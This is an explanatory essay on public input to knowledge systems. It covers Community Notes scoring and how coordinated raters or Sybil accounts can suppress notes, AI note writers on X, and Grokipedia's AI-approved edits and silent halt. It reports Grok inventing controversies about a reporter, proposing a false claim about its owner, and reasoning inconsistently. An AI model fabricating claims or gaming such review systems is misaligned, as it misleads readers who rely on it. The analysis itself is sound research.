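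This result depends on where zero lies on the viewpoint scale. If the algorithm put zero at the average rater, the larger side would be at +0.2 and the smaller at −1.8. Note A's helpfulness would then be 0.65, which is the plain vote of 82% minus the 0.17. It is unclear how close X's real scores come to this, and the simulations by Truong and colleagues can't show it because they always used two sides of equal size.

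The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give the estimate of helpfulness as

$$i_n = \frac{\text{sum of the adjusted ratings}}{n + \lambda}$$

where $n$ is the number of ratings, $\lambda$ is a constant, and "adjusted" means after subtracting the average, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. If $\lambda$ were 2, note B would score 0.43 with 1,000 ratings but only 0.36 with ten, and it would stay hidden.

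According to X's 2024 documentation, people must make ten ratings before their ratings can count. The algorithm also drops raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the notes' eventual status. Since at least March 2025, X has held every note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings. It can extend the wait by up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note would soon lose its "helpful" status.

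### Accuracy, delay and the notes nobody sees

In the best-known check of accuracy, a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Note writers have plenty of authoritative sources to link to on vaccines, so the figure may be lower for breaking news.

Displayed notes also seem to reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slaughter and colleagues that found a 46% drop in reposts once a post had a note, and an earlier study by Chuai and colleagues that found an average 62% reduction in spread. Truong and colleagues call the consensus on this effect weak, especially for the first hours after a post goes up.

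Those hours matter because notes usually arrive late. Between January 2021 and January 2025, the average delay for a displayed note was 26 hours. In a hypothetical case where three-quarters of a post's reposts came before the note, cutting the rest by 46% would reduce the total by only about 12%. According to a submission to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, public criticism of the delays prompted X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025.

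Over the same four years, X displayed only 8.3% of proposed notes. The monthly share peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025. Some of the hidden notes surely deserved to stay hidden. But Truong and colleagues also cite a study that found users never saw the notes on 74% of misleading posts that had accurate ones.

A note can stay unpublished because raters disagree about it or because hardly anyone rates it. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, 54% of the notes still marked "needs more ratings" had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing whatever the raters thought. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement.

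The simulations by Truong and colleagues also suggest that a shortage of ratings is a large part of the problem. When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm wrongly hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When the researchers copied the patchy pattern of ratings on X, it hid more than 40%, even though all the raters were honest. Their discussion gives a slightly different figure, 30–40% for the most favourable conditions. The two tests also differed in other ways, so patchy ratings may not explain the whole gap.

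### When raters coordinate

A Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note disputed a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. It had earned "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it, but about a day later it lost that status and went back to needing more ratings. Columbia Journalism Review reported the case and said Tow Center researchers had found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another one. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the subscribers brought the note down.

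Requiring agreement across viewpoints protects much better against a one-sided group that wants to publish a note than against one that wants to block it. In the example, 900 people on one side couldn't get note A displayed by themselves. But ten of the thousand people could make note B disappear by lowering approval on the smaller side from 60% to 50%, which would reduce its helpfulness from 0.43 to 0.38. B was already close to the threshold, and a more popular note would survive this change. Still, if the sides count equally, each member of the smaller side has nine times the influence of a member of the larger one.

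Truong and colleagues tested blocking on a larger scale, with 10,750 simulated raters and 20,000 notes. Some raters voted down helpful notes of one political leaning and otherwise behaved normally. When these made up about 20% of all raters, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to about 1%, while notes of the other leaning were unaffected. In the worst combination of polarised raters and skewed choices about which notes to rate, only 5% of raters had to act this way to suppress 90% of the helpful targeted notes.

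The June 2025 data from X included 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people, all misrating consistently, to suppress a whole category of notes. But a group targeting a single note only has to make up a large enough share of the people who rate it, which is presumably what the Telegram channel was trying to do. The simulated saboteurs only voted notes down, so the study doesn't show how hard it would be to get a false note displayed.

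The rule that drops unreliable raters worked well in the simulations when there were few saboteurs, but it failed when about 12% of all raters were voting down every helpful note they saw. That many saboteurs shifted the outcomes used to measure raters' reliability, so the saboteurs no longer looked unreliable.

New accounts are another weak point. Goyal and colleagues explain that the algorithm treats a rater as politically neutral until there are enough ratings to show otherwise, and that approval from raters who seem neutral is the kind that raises a note's score. Having to make ten ratings first is only a modest obstacle for someone with many Sybil accounts.

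Goyal and colleagues propose giving each rater an extra number, $\rho_u$, and replacing $i_n$ in the formula with $\rho_u i_n$. A rater's $\rho_u$ is high if their ratings closely follow the estimated quality of notes after the model accounts for politics, and low if their ratings look like noise. They tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. On notes with many ratings, the new version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the old version's accuracy. When they added coordinated attacks to the data, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less than under the old version.

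Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the quality of a note, so "accuracy" in this test refers to how quickly and steadily the method reaches an estimate. A rater who is right when most others are wrong would probably lose influence under the new version.

X has made smaller changes. The model that can delay a note now also uses data on whether the note's ratings came in bursts, as they might after an appeal on Telegram. But it can only delay a note's display, and the Kennedy note was already on display when the appeal went out.

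### Agreement is not truth

The example with 1,000 raters doesn't show which note was true. The formula would produce the same outcome even if note A were a correct statement about an election result that one side didn't want to hear, and note B were a vague remark that few people minded.

Community Notes had trouble with this kind of subject in 2024. Poynter (2024) reported that in the three days before the US presidential election, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached "helpful" status. In its sample, the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and don't divide people much. Hundreds of checkable claims, some with millions of views, had no note.

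There is a reasonable argument for accepting that some divisive posts go without notes. A correction does little good if the people who most need it dismiss it as propaganda, and Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that people on both sides trust displayed notes more than labels written by the platform. If X displayed every note that a panel of experts believed to be true, notes would appear on more divisive posts but might persuade fewer of the people who had shared them.

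The argument is weaker if the reader is an AI system that treats the notes as ground truth. A displayed note is fairly good evidence that something is wrong with a post, but the absence of one is very little evidence that the post is accurate, because raters may have rejected a note, split over it or never looked at it. A system that treated every post without a note as accurate would often be wrong.

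Agreement across political lines is also weaker evidence when people don't divide over a claim by politics. If a taxi firm says that trams are unreliable at night, left-wing and right-wing passengers have no particular reason to disagree, so approval from both is hardly better evidence than an ordinary vote.

### AI programs as note writers

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI programs and people should both write notes, while human raters alone decided which ones to display. The ratings would also be used to train the programs to write notes that people with different views find helpful, a method the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. Hillel and colleagues showed that malicious users could exploit a similar method, training a chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down. Requiring agreement across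 viewpoints should make it harder for one faction to steer the programs, but this is a reasonable guess that has not yet been tested.

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Anyone can apply to run one, but its 50 most recent notes must first pass automatic checks. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier may flag no more than 2% as abusive. A model trained on earlier ratings also predicts whether raters would like the notes. None of this shows whether a linked page supports the note, and Zhemao's references got through on Chinese Wikipedia because that same check was missing.

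After that, each writer has a daily limit that depends on its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{not helpful}}{\text{all notes counted}}$$

A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. X labels the notes as AI-written when it shows them to raters.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage was smaller among raters further to the left or right, and shrank faster on the right. Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The researchers attribute this gap to timing. Their program had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to come later and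 received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for the human notes. Having fewer ratings lowers a note's score.

They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 to 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been displayed was too small to be reliable. These results all measure approval, so they don't show that the AI notes were more accurate.

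The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. It uses the company's Grok models, including one trained on Community Notes data much as Li and colleagues had proposed. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. It uses relatively few ratings partly because it checks them every minute and deletes a note that seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves the volunteers' time, but a few hostile early raters might get a good note deleted before anyone else has judged it.

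Miller and colleagues say that AI writing adds to what people write. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started. But if the Community Writer's share was still 52%, all other writers produced about 11% fewer displayed notes than before ($0.48 \times 1.86 \approx 0.89$), and some of those writers were AI programs too. The programs may have replaced some human writing, or people may have been leaving anyway. The share of authors still active six months after their first note had already dropped from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

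AI writers could also make the gap on divisive subjects worse. A program designed for a high hit rate would tend to avoid posts on which raters seldom agree, and the Community Writer filters posts with a model that predicts which ones will end up with a displayed note. On the largest feed of candidate posts, this model kept only 17%. The feed included 73% of the posts on which a human-written note had succeeded before filtering and 56% afterwards, so the model discarded some posts on which raters did agree. Miller and colleagues don't say how many of these were about politics.

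In February 2026 X added collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) covers all 19,146 versions from the first three months. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and it rarely adopted opinions about whether the post needed a note. The suggestions generally made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. But collaborative notes reached "helpful" status less often than notes written by people or AI programs alone, largely because too few people rated them. The comparison is a little unfair, since most collaborative notes were on posts that had attracted no other notes, and such posts probably attract fewer raters.

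## Grokipedia: public suggestions approved by an AI model

Readers of Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, can suggest changes, but only the AI model Grok can approve them. This reverses the roles on Community Notes, where AI programs can write notes but human raters decide which ones appear. In the first months Grok approved about 70% of suggestions, often within minutes, but nobody has measured how many of the approved changes were correct. In late April 2026 Grok stopped making decisions for about five months, and the site didn't tell the people who were still sending suggestions.

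### How a suggestion becomes an edit

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 machine-written articles. Musk wanted an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered too liberal, but the company's AI model, Grok, started from hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's own articles. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages that Wikipedia's editors had often changed and reverted. Grok's choices therefore tended to replace the editors' choices on the subjects they disagreed about.

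A reader suggests a change by highlighting a passage, clicking a button and filling in a form, optionally adding new text and sources. Grok marks the suggestion as approved or rejected. An approved suggestion should change to "implemented" once the new text is in the article. Approving a change and adding it to the article are separate steps, so an approved change can fail to reach readers.

PolitiFact (2025) reported in November that readers couldn't view past edits and that it was unclear whether Grok or a person corrected errors. By December, each article had a log of Grok's decisions and reasons. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, Hart's article for The Verge, described the log as a tiny pop-up that readers had to scroll through, with no way to sort entries or see where the text had changed. Hart also found no guidelines on style or sources.

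Grok also sends suggestions to itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported, from an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, that Grok's own suggestions had grown to more than three-quarters of the total. Many seemed to come from trending topics and daily news on X. Grok approved two-thirds of its own suggestions, compared with 70% of those from humans.

Grok rejects a third of its own suggestions, which is somewhat reassuring. In one case it proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected this as too minor. But that decision was about importance. If Grok gets a fact wrong when it writes a suggestion, it may well make the same mistake when it reviews it, so the review is a weak check on facts.

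### Who sends the suggestions, and how many get through

The largest analysis is DiResta and Robertson (2026), *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They typed the 10,000 most common words from Grokipedia's page titles into its search box, which suggests the most-viewed matching pages. They found about 300,000 pages this way, of which 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggestions in total. The method deliberately favours popular pages, so the results may not hold for obscure ones.

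Grok made 57.8% of the suggestions in this sample. The Tow Center's figure is higher, perhaps because it covers the months after Grok's suggestions surged in December, while the later sample also includes months when only humans made suggestions.

Before the halt, Grok approved 76.5% of the suggestions tagged "factual" in Grokipedia's system. The tag was on 97% of all suggestions, and DiResta and Robertson argue from this that spam didn't overwhelm the site. But the tag seems to describe the kind of change requested, so a false claim about a person's career would presumably get it too, which weakens their argument. The Tow Center's data did contain spam, vandalism and attempts to give articles a political slant.

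Among human contributors, 13 people made 42.6% of the requests, or nearly 40,000. The most prolific submitted more than 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages, an average of nearly 30 a day since the launch. More than half of all contributors made only one suggestion.

This concentration isn't necessarily bad, since people who care that much probably fix a lot of errors. But their interests and mistakes strongly influence the pages they edit, and no other reader has to agree before a change goes in. They have also seen thousands of Grok's decisions, which gives them many chances to learn what it accepts. Nobody has shown that any of them used this experience to get false claims approved.

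A contributor's record could help an approver decide how carefully to check a suggestion. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, other users review suggested edits. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) found that a contributor's earlier acceptance rate was the best single predictor of whether a new edit would succeed. It is unclear whether Grok considers such records.

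### The halt

The editing process stopped in stages. PPC Land, citing DiResta and Robertson's analysis, reported that Grokipedia stopped marking approved suggestions as implemented after 22 March. This left 8,658 that Grok had approved but never applied. Grok's suggestions to itself ended between March and mid-April. On 24 April it approved 12 suggestions for the ChatGPT entry, and every later one was still waiting in August.

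DiResta and Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they suggested adding an undisputed fact about one of Musk's own companies, that SpaceX had gone public on 12 June. The suggestion stayed in the queue with identical ones from other users. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text of any page.

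By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Humans had sent an average of 216 a week since April, or only about 3,000 by the time of the analysis. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the queue was already there when Grok stopped. In that case, the Tow Center's median decision time of about three minutes during the first months could leave out thousands of suggestions that got no answer.

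The log had also become unreliable. Each suggestion is tied to the passage the user highlighted, and around 14 March Grokipedia rewrote so much text that many of these passages disappeared. The software then relabelled past approvals as rejections, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The entry for the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved suggestions from the week of the launch. Nine now appear as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article. The 76.5% approval rate may therefore be too low, unless the researchers corrected for this.

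xAI didn't explain the halt. In *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta*, a podcast by Klonick, DiResta and Patja (2026), DiResta said that Grok had posted on X that edits had stopped and had linked this to work on the model. She wondered whether it was partly repeating her own article.

The site became active again in late September, according to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). In early October, TecnoAndroid's *Grokipedia è tornata online* described a new design and a page listing recent edits, and reported that Grok still decided which of the readers' changes to accept. Neither report mentions what happened to the 13,002 suggestions.

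### Similar requests, opposite answers

Grok's individual decisions show more about how it reviews suggestions than the totals do. Hart found that one user had asked for verification of a quotation on Musk's page linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates. Grok rejected the request as unnecessary, but it approved a similar request with different wording and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary.

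Two decisions can't show how often this happens, and the page may have changed between them. Hart also found that Grok had correctly refused repeated requests to lower the stated number of deaths in the Holocaust.

Reviewing suggestions one at a time caused a different problem on Musk's page. Some contributors wanted the article to use his transgender daughter's current name and pronouns, and others wanted her former ones. Grok's piecemeal changes left it with a mixture of both.

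In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, New York Times reporter Charlie Savage (2026) made a more serious complaint, that his entry got his basic biography right but invented several controversies. According to the entry, for instance, a National Review writer had accused him of selectively quoting a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement in an article of 30 July 2020. That article didn't exist. Savage had in fact criticised the writer, who conceded the main point, and the entry's footnote linked to the concession.

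In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), Savage recounts that a reader who had already sent Grokipedia over 100 suggestions offered to help him. She first asked Grok to read his blog post, confirm that it was accurate and make any necessary corrections. Grok refused. It said the request was too vague and questioned the post's reliability because Savage had published it himself and had a motive to counter criticism.

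Savage thought this was reasonable as a general policy, and a careful human editor might have refused too. But such a policy is hard to satisfy when the event never happened, because reliable sources don't publish statements that a nonexistent article doesn't exist.

The reader tried again with a single claim, this time adding a Justice Department press release showing that the lawyer pleaded guilty on 19 August, so nobody could have quoted the agreement in July. Grok deleted the claim. It also cited Savage's blog post as reliable because it came from the subject of the article, though it had earlier given much the same fact as a reason to doubt the post.

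The second request was better, and Grok reached the right result, but its reasoning about the blog post is worrying. If a denial counts as reliable because it comes from the person concerned, a politician could use the same argument to get a true criticism removed, especially one that few other sources mention. Savage later got most of the remaining false claims fixed or deleted, but he is an experienced reporter who knew the facts and had the patience to keep trying.

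In a third kind of case reported by CJR, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him. It did so on 31 January 2026, the day after the release of a new batch that mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't say whether Grok approved the suggestion, so this is evidence that Grok can propose a false statement about its owner, but not that it approved one.

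### Why an approval rate is not an accuracy rate

Suppose readers send 1,000 suggestions, of which 700 are correct. Three very different approvers could each accept 700 of them.

| Approver | Correct suggestions approved | Wrong suggestions approved | Approval rate | Approved changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 700 | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| Decides at random | 490 | 210 | 70% | 70% |
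| Falls for confident wording | 400 | 300 | 70% | 57% |

More generally, if $q$ is the share of suggestions that are correct, $s$ the share of correct ones that the approver accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong ones it accepts, then

$$\text{approval rate} = qs + (1-q)f \qquad \text{accuracy of approved changes} = \frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)f}$$

The Tow Center measured the approval rate, as did DiResta and Robertson, but nobody has published $q$, $s$ or $f$ for Grokipedia. Comparing approval rates between sites doesn't help much either. Stack Overflow's reviewers approve a larger share of suggested edits than Grok did, rejecting about one in six, but they may receive better suggestions.

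Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. His Wikipedia article had no errors, but it was only 700 words long, compared with 5,600 for Grokipedia's. At Grokipedia's error rate, a 700-word article would have about four errors. This is one person's count for one subject, and it covers everything Grok wrote, so it doesn't show how well Grok judges suggestions.

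A cheaper method is to see which edits last. *HelloFresh* (2024), a test of AI models as judges of Wikipedia edits, treats an edit as correct if the paragraph then stays unchanged through at least

$$N = 2 + \frac{L_p}{10}$$

further edits elsewhere in the article, where $L_p$ is the number of paragraphs. In an article of 40 paragraphs, an edit has to survive six others. This assumes that somebody would have fixed a bad edit by then. On Grokipedia it would mostly measure whether Grok still agreed with itself, since Grok decides the later edits too. And between late April and late September no edits came along to test the earlier ones.

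Measuring Grok's accuracy properly would require a random sample of approved and rejected suggestions, with the text before and after each change. Reviewers who don't know Grok's decisions would check each claim against sources. The study should report contested topics separately, because a high average could hide errors on them if most suggestions were about simple facts such as dates and football results. It should also submit the same claims in several wordings to see how often Grok's decision changes, preferably on a private copy of the site so that readers don't see the false claims.

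xAI could presumably run such a study whenever it liked. It has become harder for outsiders, because the public feed of edits that the Tow Center used stopped working between mid-January and early March 2026. Anyone who relied on the article logs would also count some approvals as rejections.

### When other AI systems cite the result

Other AI systems retrieve Grokipedia's pages and use them as evidence. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the web analytics company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. That was only 1.4% of Wikipedia's total of about 25 million. But a suggestion that Grok approves can still reach people who have never visited the site. They see what looks like a reference to an encyclopedia, with no sign that an anonymous reader proposed the sentence and an AI model approved it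 in three minutes.

It is unknown how many of these citations lead to text that came from a suggestion. Most of them probably lead to text that Grok wrote by itself, which sometimes relies on very poor sources. *What did Elon change?* (2025), an analysis of the first version, counted 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars, compared with none of either on English Wikipedia. These are a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations, but when ChatGPT cites a Grokipedia article, the user would have to check that article's own citations to discover that a claim came from InfoWars.

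The halt also affected these systems. An assistant that consulted the SpaceX entry in July would have found no mention of the company's stock market listing and no warning that the page was out of date. The damage may have been limited, because a search consultant reported in August that Grokipedia had dropped sharply in Google's results. PPC Land thought the lack of fresh content explained the drop. The Ahrefs count was published before the halt, so it can't show whether AI systems also cited the site less afterward.

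### Which faults come from using an AI model

Some of Grokipedia's problems would probably affect other sites with an AI model as sole approver. Human editors also contradict themselves, but Grok answers in three minutes and gives reasons, so a person can rewrite a request and try again many times in an afternoon. This helped Savage's reader remove a falsehood, but it would also help a taxi firm that wanted to insert one. A site could make this harder by limiting repeated requests or showing the approver its earlier decisions.

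Grok is a weak check on its own suggestions because the same model makes and reviews them. A different model might catch more of Grok's errors, although models trained on similar text may share some false beliefs.

AI approval also has advantages, because an AI model can eventually give the right answer when human raters don't agree on one. DiResta described a case on X, where users often ask Grok whether a post is true. A screenshot from the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary seemed to show that one candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received no votes in a batch of about 24,000 ballots. The screenshot was genuine but misleading, because the count updated his total a moment later. Grok told people for a while that the claim was true, then gave the right answer after the Associated Press and others corrected the claim. The raters on Community Notes never agreed on a note.

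xAI was responsible for other faults. People whose requests Grok refused could not appeal to a human, the log of past decisions was inaccurate, and xAI let readers keep filling in a form that nobody was processing. A site with human reviewers could have the same faults, and xAI could have avoided them without replacing Grok. DiResta considers the lack of an announcement a bigger problem than the halt. xAI could have used a notice at the top of each page to tell readers and other AI systems that the text might be out of date.

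The halt also partly reflects a risk of automation. DiResta argues that if people were more involved, some would keep working when the software stopped. That seems plausible for an encyclopedia with thousands of volunteers, but volunteers don't keep everything running. For example, the English Wikipedia's software for pending changes is unmaintained.

Savage suspects another cause, that xAI designed Grok to include conservative criticism of whatever it covers, so it invents some when it can't find any. He inferred this from his own entry and hasn't seen Grok's instructions. If he is right, a more capable model with the same instructions might also invent criticism, and might then be less likely to approve suggestions to remove it.

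## The arguments for and against letting the public write directly

Direct writing gets corrections to readers faster than any review can, and it prevents a halt like Grokipedia's, which left readers' corrections waiting for months. But it lets mistakes and lies through just as fast. The better choice depends mainly on what share of edits are harmful, how long a harmful edit stays up and how long review takes. In a simple calculation with invented figures, review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 23 hours when one edit in twenty is harmful, but it has to take less than about two hours when only one in two hundred is.

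### What the public knows first

The transport authority can't monitor 10,000 entries by itself. If each one changed once a year, about 27 would go out of date every day, and a passenger at the stop would often know before any clerk did. A wheelchair user who finds the lift broken at 09:00 could warn the next passenger by 09:01 if she could edit the entry. If her report has to wait for a clerk, who approves it at 14:00, and an engineer has fixed the lift at 13:00, the entry will then list a working lift as broken.

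Defenders of review can reply that it only delays her, since she can still report the lift. This is a good reply when the information is a fare that will stay the same until next year, but a weak one when the lift will be working again by lunchtime. Defenders can also argue that people with local knowledge often have a stake in what gets written. A restaurant's owner knows its opening hours better than anyone, but also has the most reason to exaggerate how good it is.

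People whom an entry describes wrongly have a stronger claim to edit it than other contributors, because they usually know the truth and are harmed by the error. Savage had to ask Grokipedia repeatedly to remove controversies that Grok had invented about him. With an edit button, he could have deleted them himself. But the same button would let a politician delete a true report of a conviction. It also wouldn't help people who don't know what an entry says about them. Open editing let false claims about John Seigenthaler into Wikipedia, and they stayed up for months even though he could have removed them at any time.

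Review by the owner does little to correct the owner's errors and biases. The transport authority might list a station as step-free because it has a lift, even though the lift is out of order every other week. Passengers can complain, but the clerk who judges their complaints works for the authority. Letting everyone edit the entry would bypass the clerk, but the people who edit may not be typical passengers. On Grokipedia, 13 people made over 40% of the human suggestions in the largest sample. An outside reviewer, or a public list of rejected proposals with reasons, would probably address the owner's errors and biases better than direct writing.

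### Does review drive contributors away?

Volunteer editors like to see their work appear right away. If it goes into a queue instead, some may not contribute again, and a store that depends on volunteers could slowly lose them. This was a common worry about Wikipedia's Flagged Revisions.

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, found that review did less damage than critics had expected. They studied 17 language editions, including the German one, and compared the year before each adopted the extension with the year after. They counted the edits that readers could see before editors rejected them, and measured the change against each edition's normal variation. The number fell by about 1.8 standard deviations both for people without accounts and for people making their first edit with an account, and by 1.3 for all editors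 together. Some evidence suggested that review discouraged people without accounts, but its effects on the number and quality of edits were moderate at most.

This weakens the argument about contributors but doesn't refute it. The study treated an edit as low-quality if another editor reverted it, so a good edit that a reviewer wrongly rejected would count as a success for the system. It also gave every language edition the same weight, so the one in Interlingua, an invented language with few speakers, counted as much as the German one. And a year may be too short for a gradual loss of volunteers to show. The researchers also found no measurable improvement in newcomers' edits, although some advocates of review had expected it to teach newcomers to make better ones.

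The delay also falls almost entirely on new and occasional contributors. In the German edition, an account needs at least 300 edits before it automatically gains the right to publish without review, so a passenger who only ever corrects one tram time would have to wait for a reviewer.

Running such a system also takes work. In April 2017, Wikipedia stopped adding Flagged Revisions to more editions because of technical problems and the high staffing costs of configuring and maintaining it. Tran and colleagues also point out that reviewing leaves volunteers less time to write.

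### When there is no timetable to check

Public input on disputed values needs a different justification. A clerk can check the time of the last tram in a timetable, but no record shows whether a chatbot should put free speech ahead of avoiding offence. If a company decides this alone, its answer affects millions of people who had no say. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites Iason Gabriel's argument that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, instead of trying to program in the true moral theory. People may accept a rule they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. Huang and colleagues add that the people a system harms are well placed to recognise the harm.

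In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried such a procedure. They asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, then used the result as a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a model. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but no statement went directly into the constitution. The organisers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that this kind of training couldn't put into effect, such as one telling the AI to report illegal activity.

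They then ranked the statements by how well different groups agreed on them. Polis, the online platform they used, sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and here it found two. Each statement's score was

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and miss it, while one with 86% support in each group would score 0.74 and pass. The organisers chose this cut-off because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which made the training more likely to work. They had no principled reason for it. They also reworded some statements and merged similar ones.

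*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because multiplying the two figures allows a small group to block something a large one wants. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If a minority made up 5% of each group and opposed a statement unanimously, the statement would still score 0.90 as long as everyone else agreed.

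The resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well on tests of language and maths. So public input needn't make a model worse. The case that it made the model more legitimate is weaker, because the organisers wrote the 21 statements that started the discussion and screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Huang and colleagues are open about these choices, and any such exercise would require similar ones.

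OpenAI used public input to revise rules it had already written. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the company turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred some and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but it decided which proposals to accept. The company says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in methods of this kind.

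Letting the public write directly would hardly be fairer, because whoever edited the constitution last would set the rule for everybody, and a determined group could edit more often than anyone else. The legitimacy argument is a good reason to give the public more power over the decision, but not to leave it to whoever happens to be editing.

### One write, many readers

A false entry reaches far more people than a misleading question, as the Harbour Street example showed, and someone who wants to do damage will probably target an entry that many people rely on. A false closure notice for the central station is as easy to write as one for the last stop on the line, and it may reach a hundred times as many passengers.

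The usual reply is that busy entries also have more people watching them. This helps on Wikipedia, where most people who read a false sentence can also fix it. Zhemao's hoaxes probably lasted so long because few of their readers knew the subject. An AI system weakens this protection because passengers who ask the assistant see its answer but not the entry behind it, so they don't notice odd wording or a recent edit and can't undo it. An entry could supply hundreds of answers a day even if no one had looked at it for months.

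The assistant can also make a weak source look more reliable than it is. Schneier on Security warns that AI systems working from corrupted data can produce flawed outputs that "appear valid on the surface". A forum comment with three spelling mistakes and no replies makes readers cautious, but an assistant may repeat its claim in the same polished wording it would use for the official timetable. Operators can partly answer this objection by showing the source and date next to each claim, which helps people who look at them, though it is unclear how many do. Showing a source and date is much harder for claims that a model learned in training.

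### Cheap accounts

A vandal needs only one account to make an unvetted write, so extra accounts matter mostly after the write has been made. Blocking the vandal achieves little if they can open another account in a minute, and asking for a second opinion doesn't help much if they can use another account to give it. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard it is to prevent one party from posing as many. The paper is about computers on a network, but most of its reasoning also applies to people with accounts.

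Douceur considers a system that has no trusted authority to confirm participants' identities. One way to check that two strangers are different people is to set them a task that a single participant couldn't do twice, such as a puzzle that needs most of a computer's power. But the weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, so an attacker with ten times that participant's resources can pass as ten people. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or an attacker can use one computer to pass it repeatedly under any number of names. The waiting period for Wikipedia's semi-protected pages is an even weaker test of this kind, because one person can let fifty accounts age at once.

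Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, anyone who controls five accepted accounts can admit as many more as they like. Even someone who starts with none could approach different groups of five members at different times, using a new identity for each group. If 1,000 honest members don't coordinate their tests, they could accept up to 200 such identities. Douceur concludes that preventing the attack without a central authority would require conditions that no large system can meet, including nearly equal resources for everyone and simultaneous tests across the whole system.

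*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification, in which a central authority verifies identities, the only approach with the potential to eliminate the attack completely. But the authority has to ensure that each person gets only one identity. In practice this requires a manual or in-person check, which is expensive and can delay everyone. The authority also has to discover and cancel stolen identities. An identity check would be excessive for a passenger reporting a broken lift, and it would put off a tram driver who wants to correct a false safety record anonymously.

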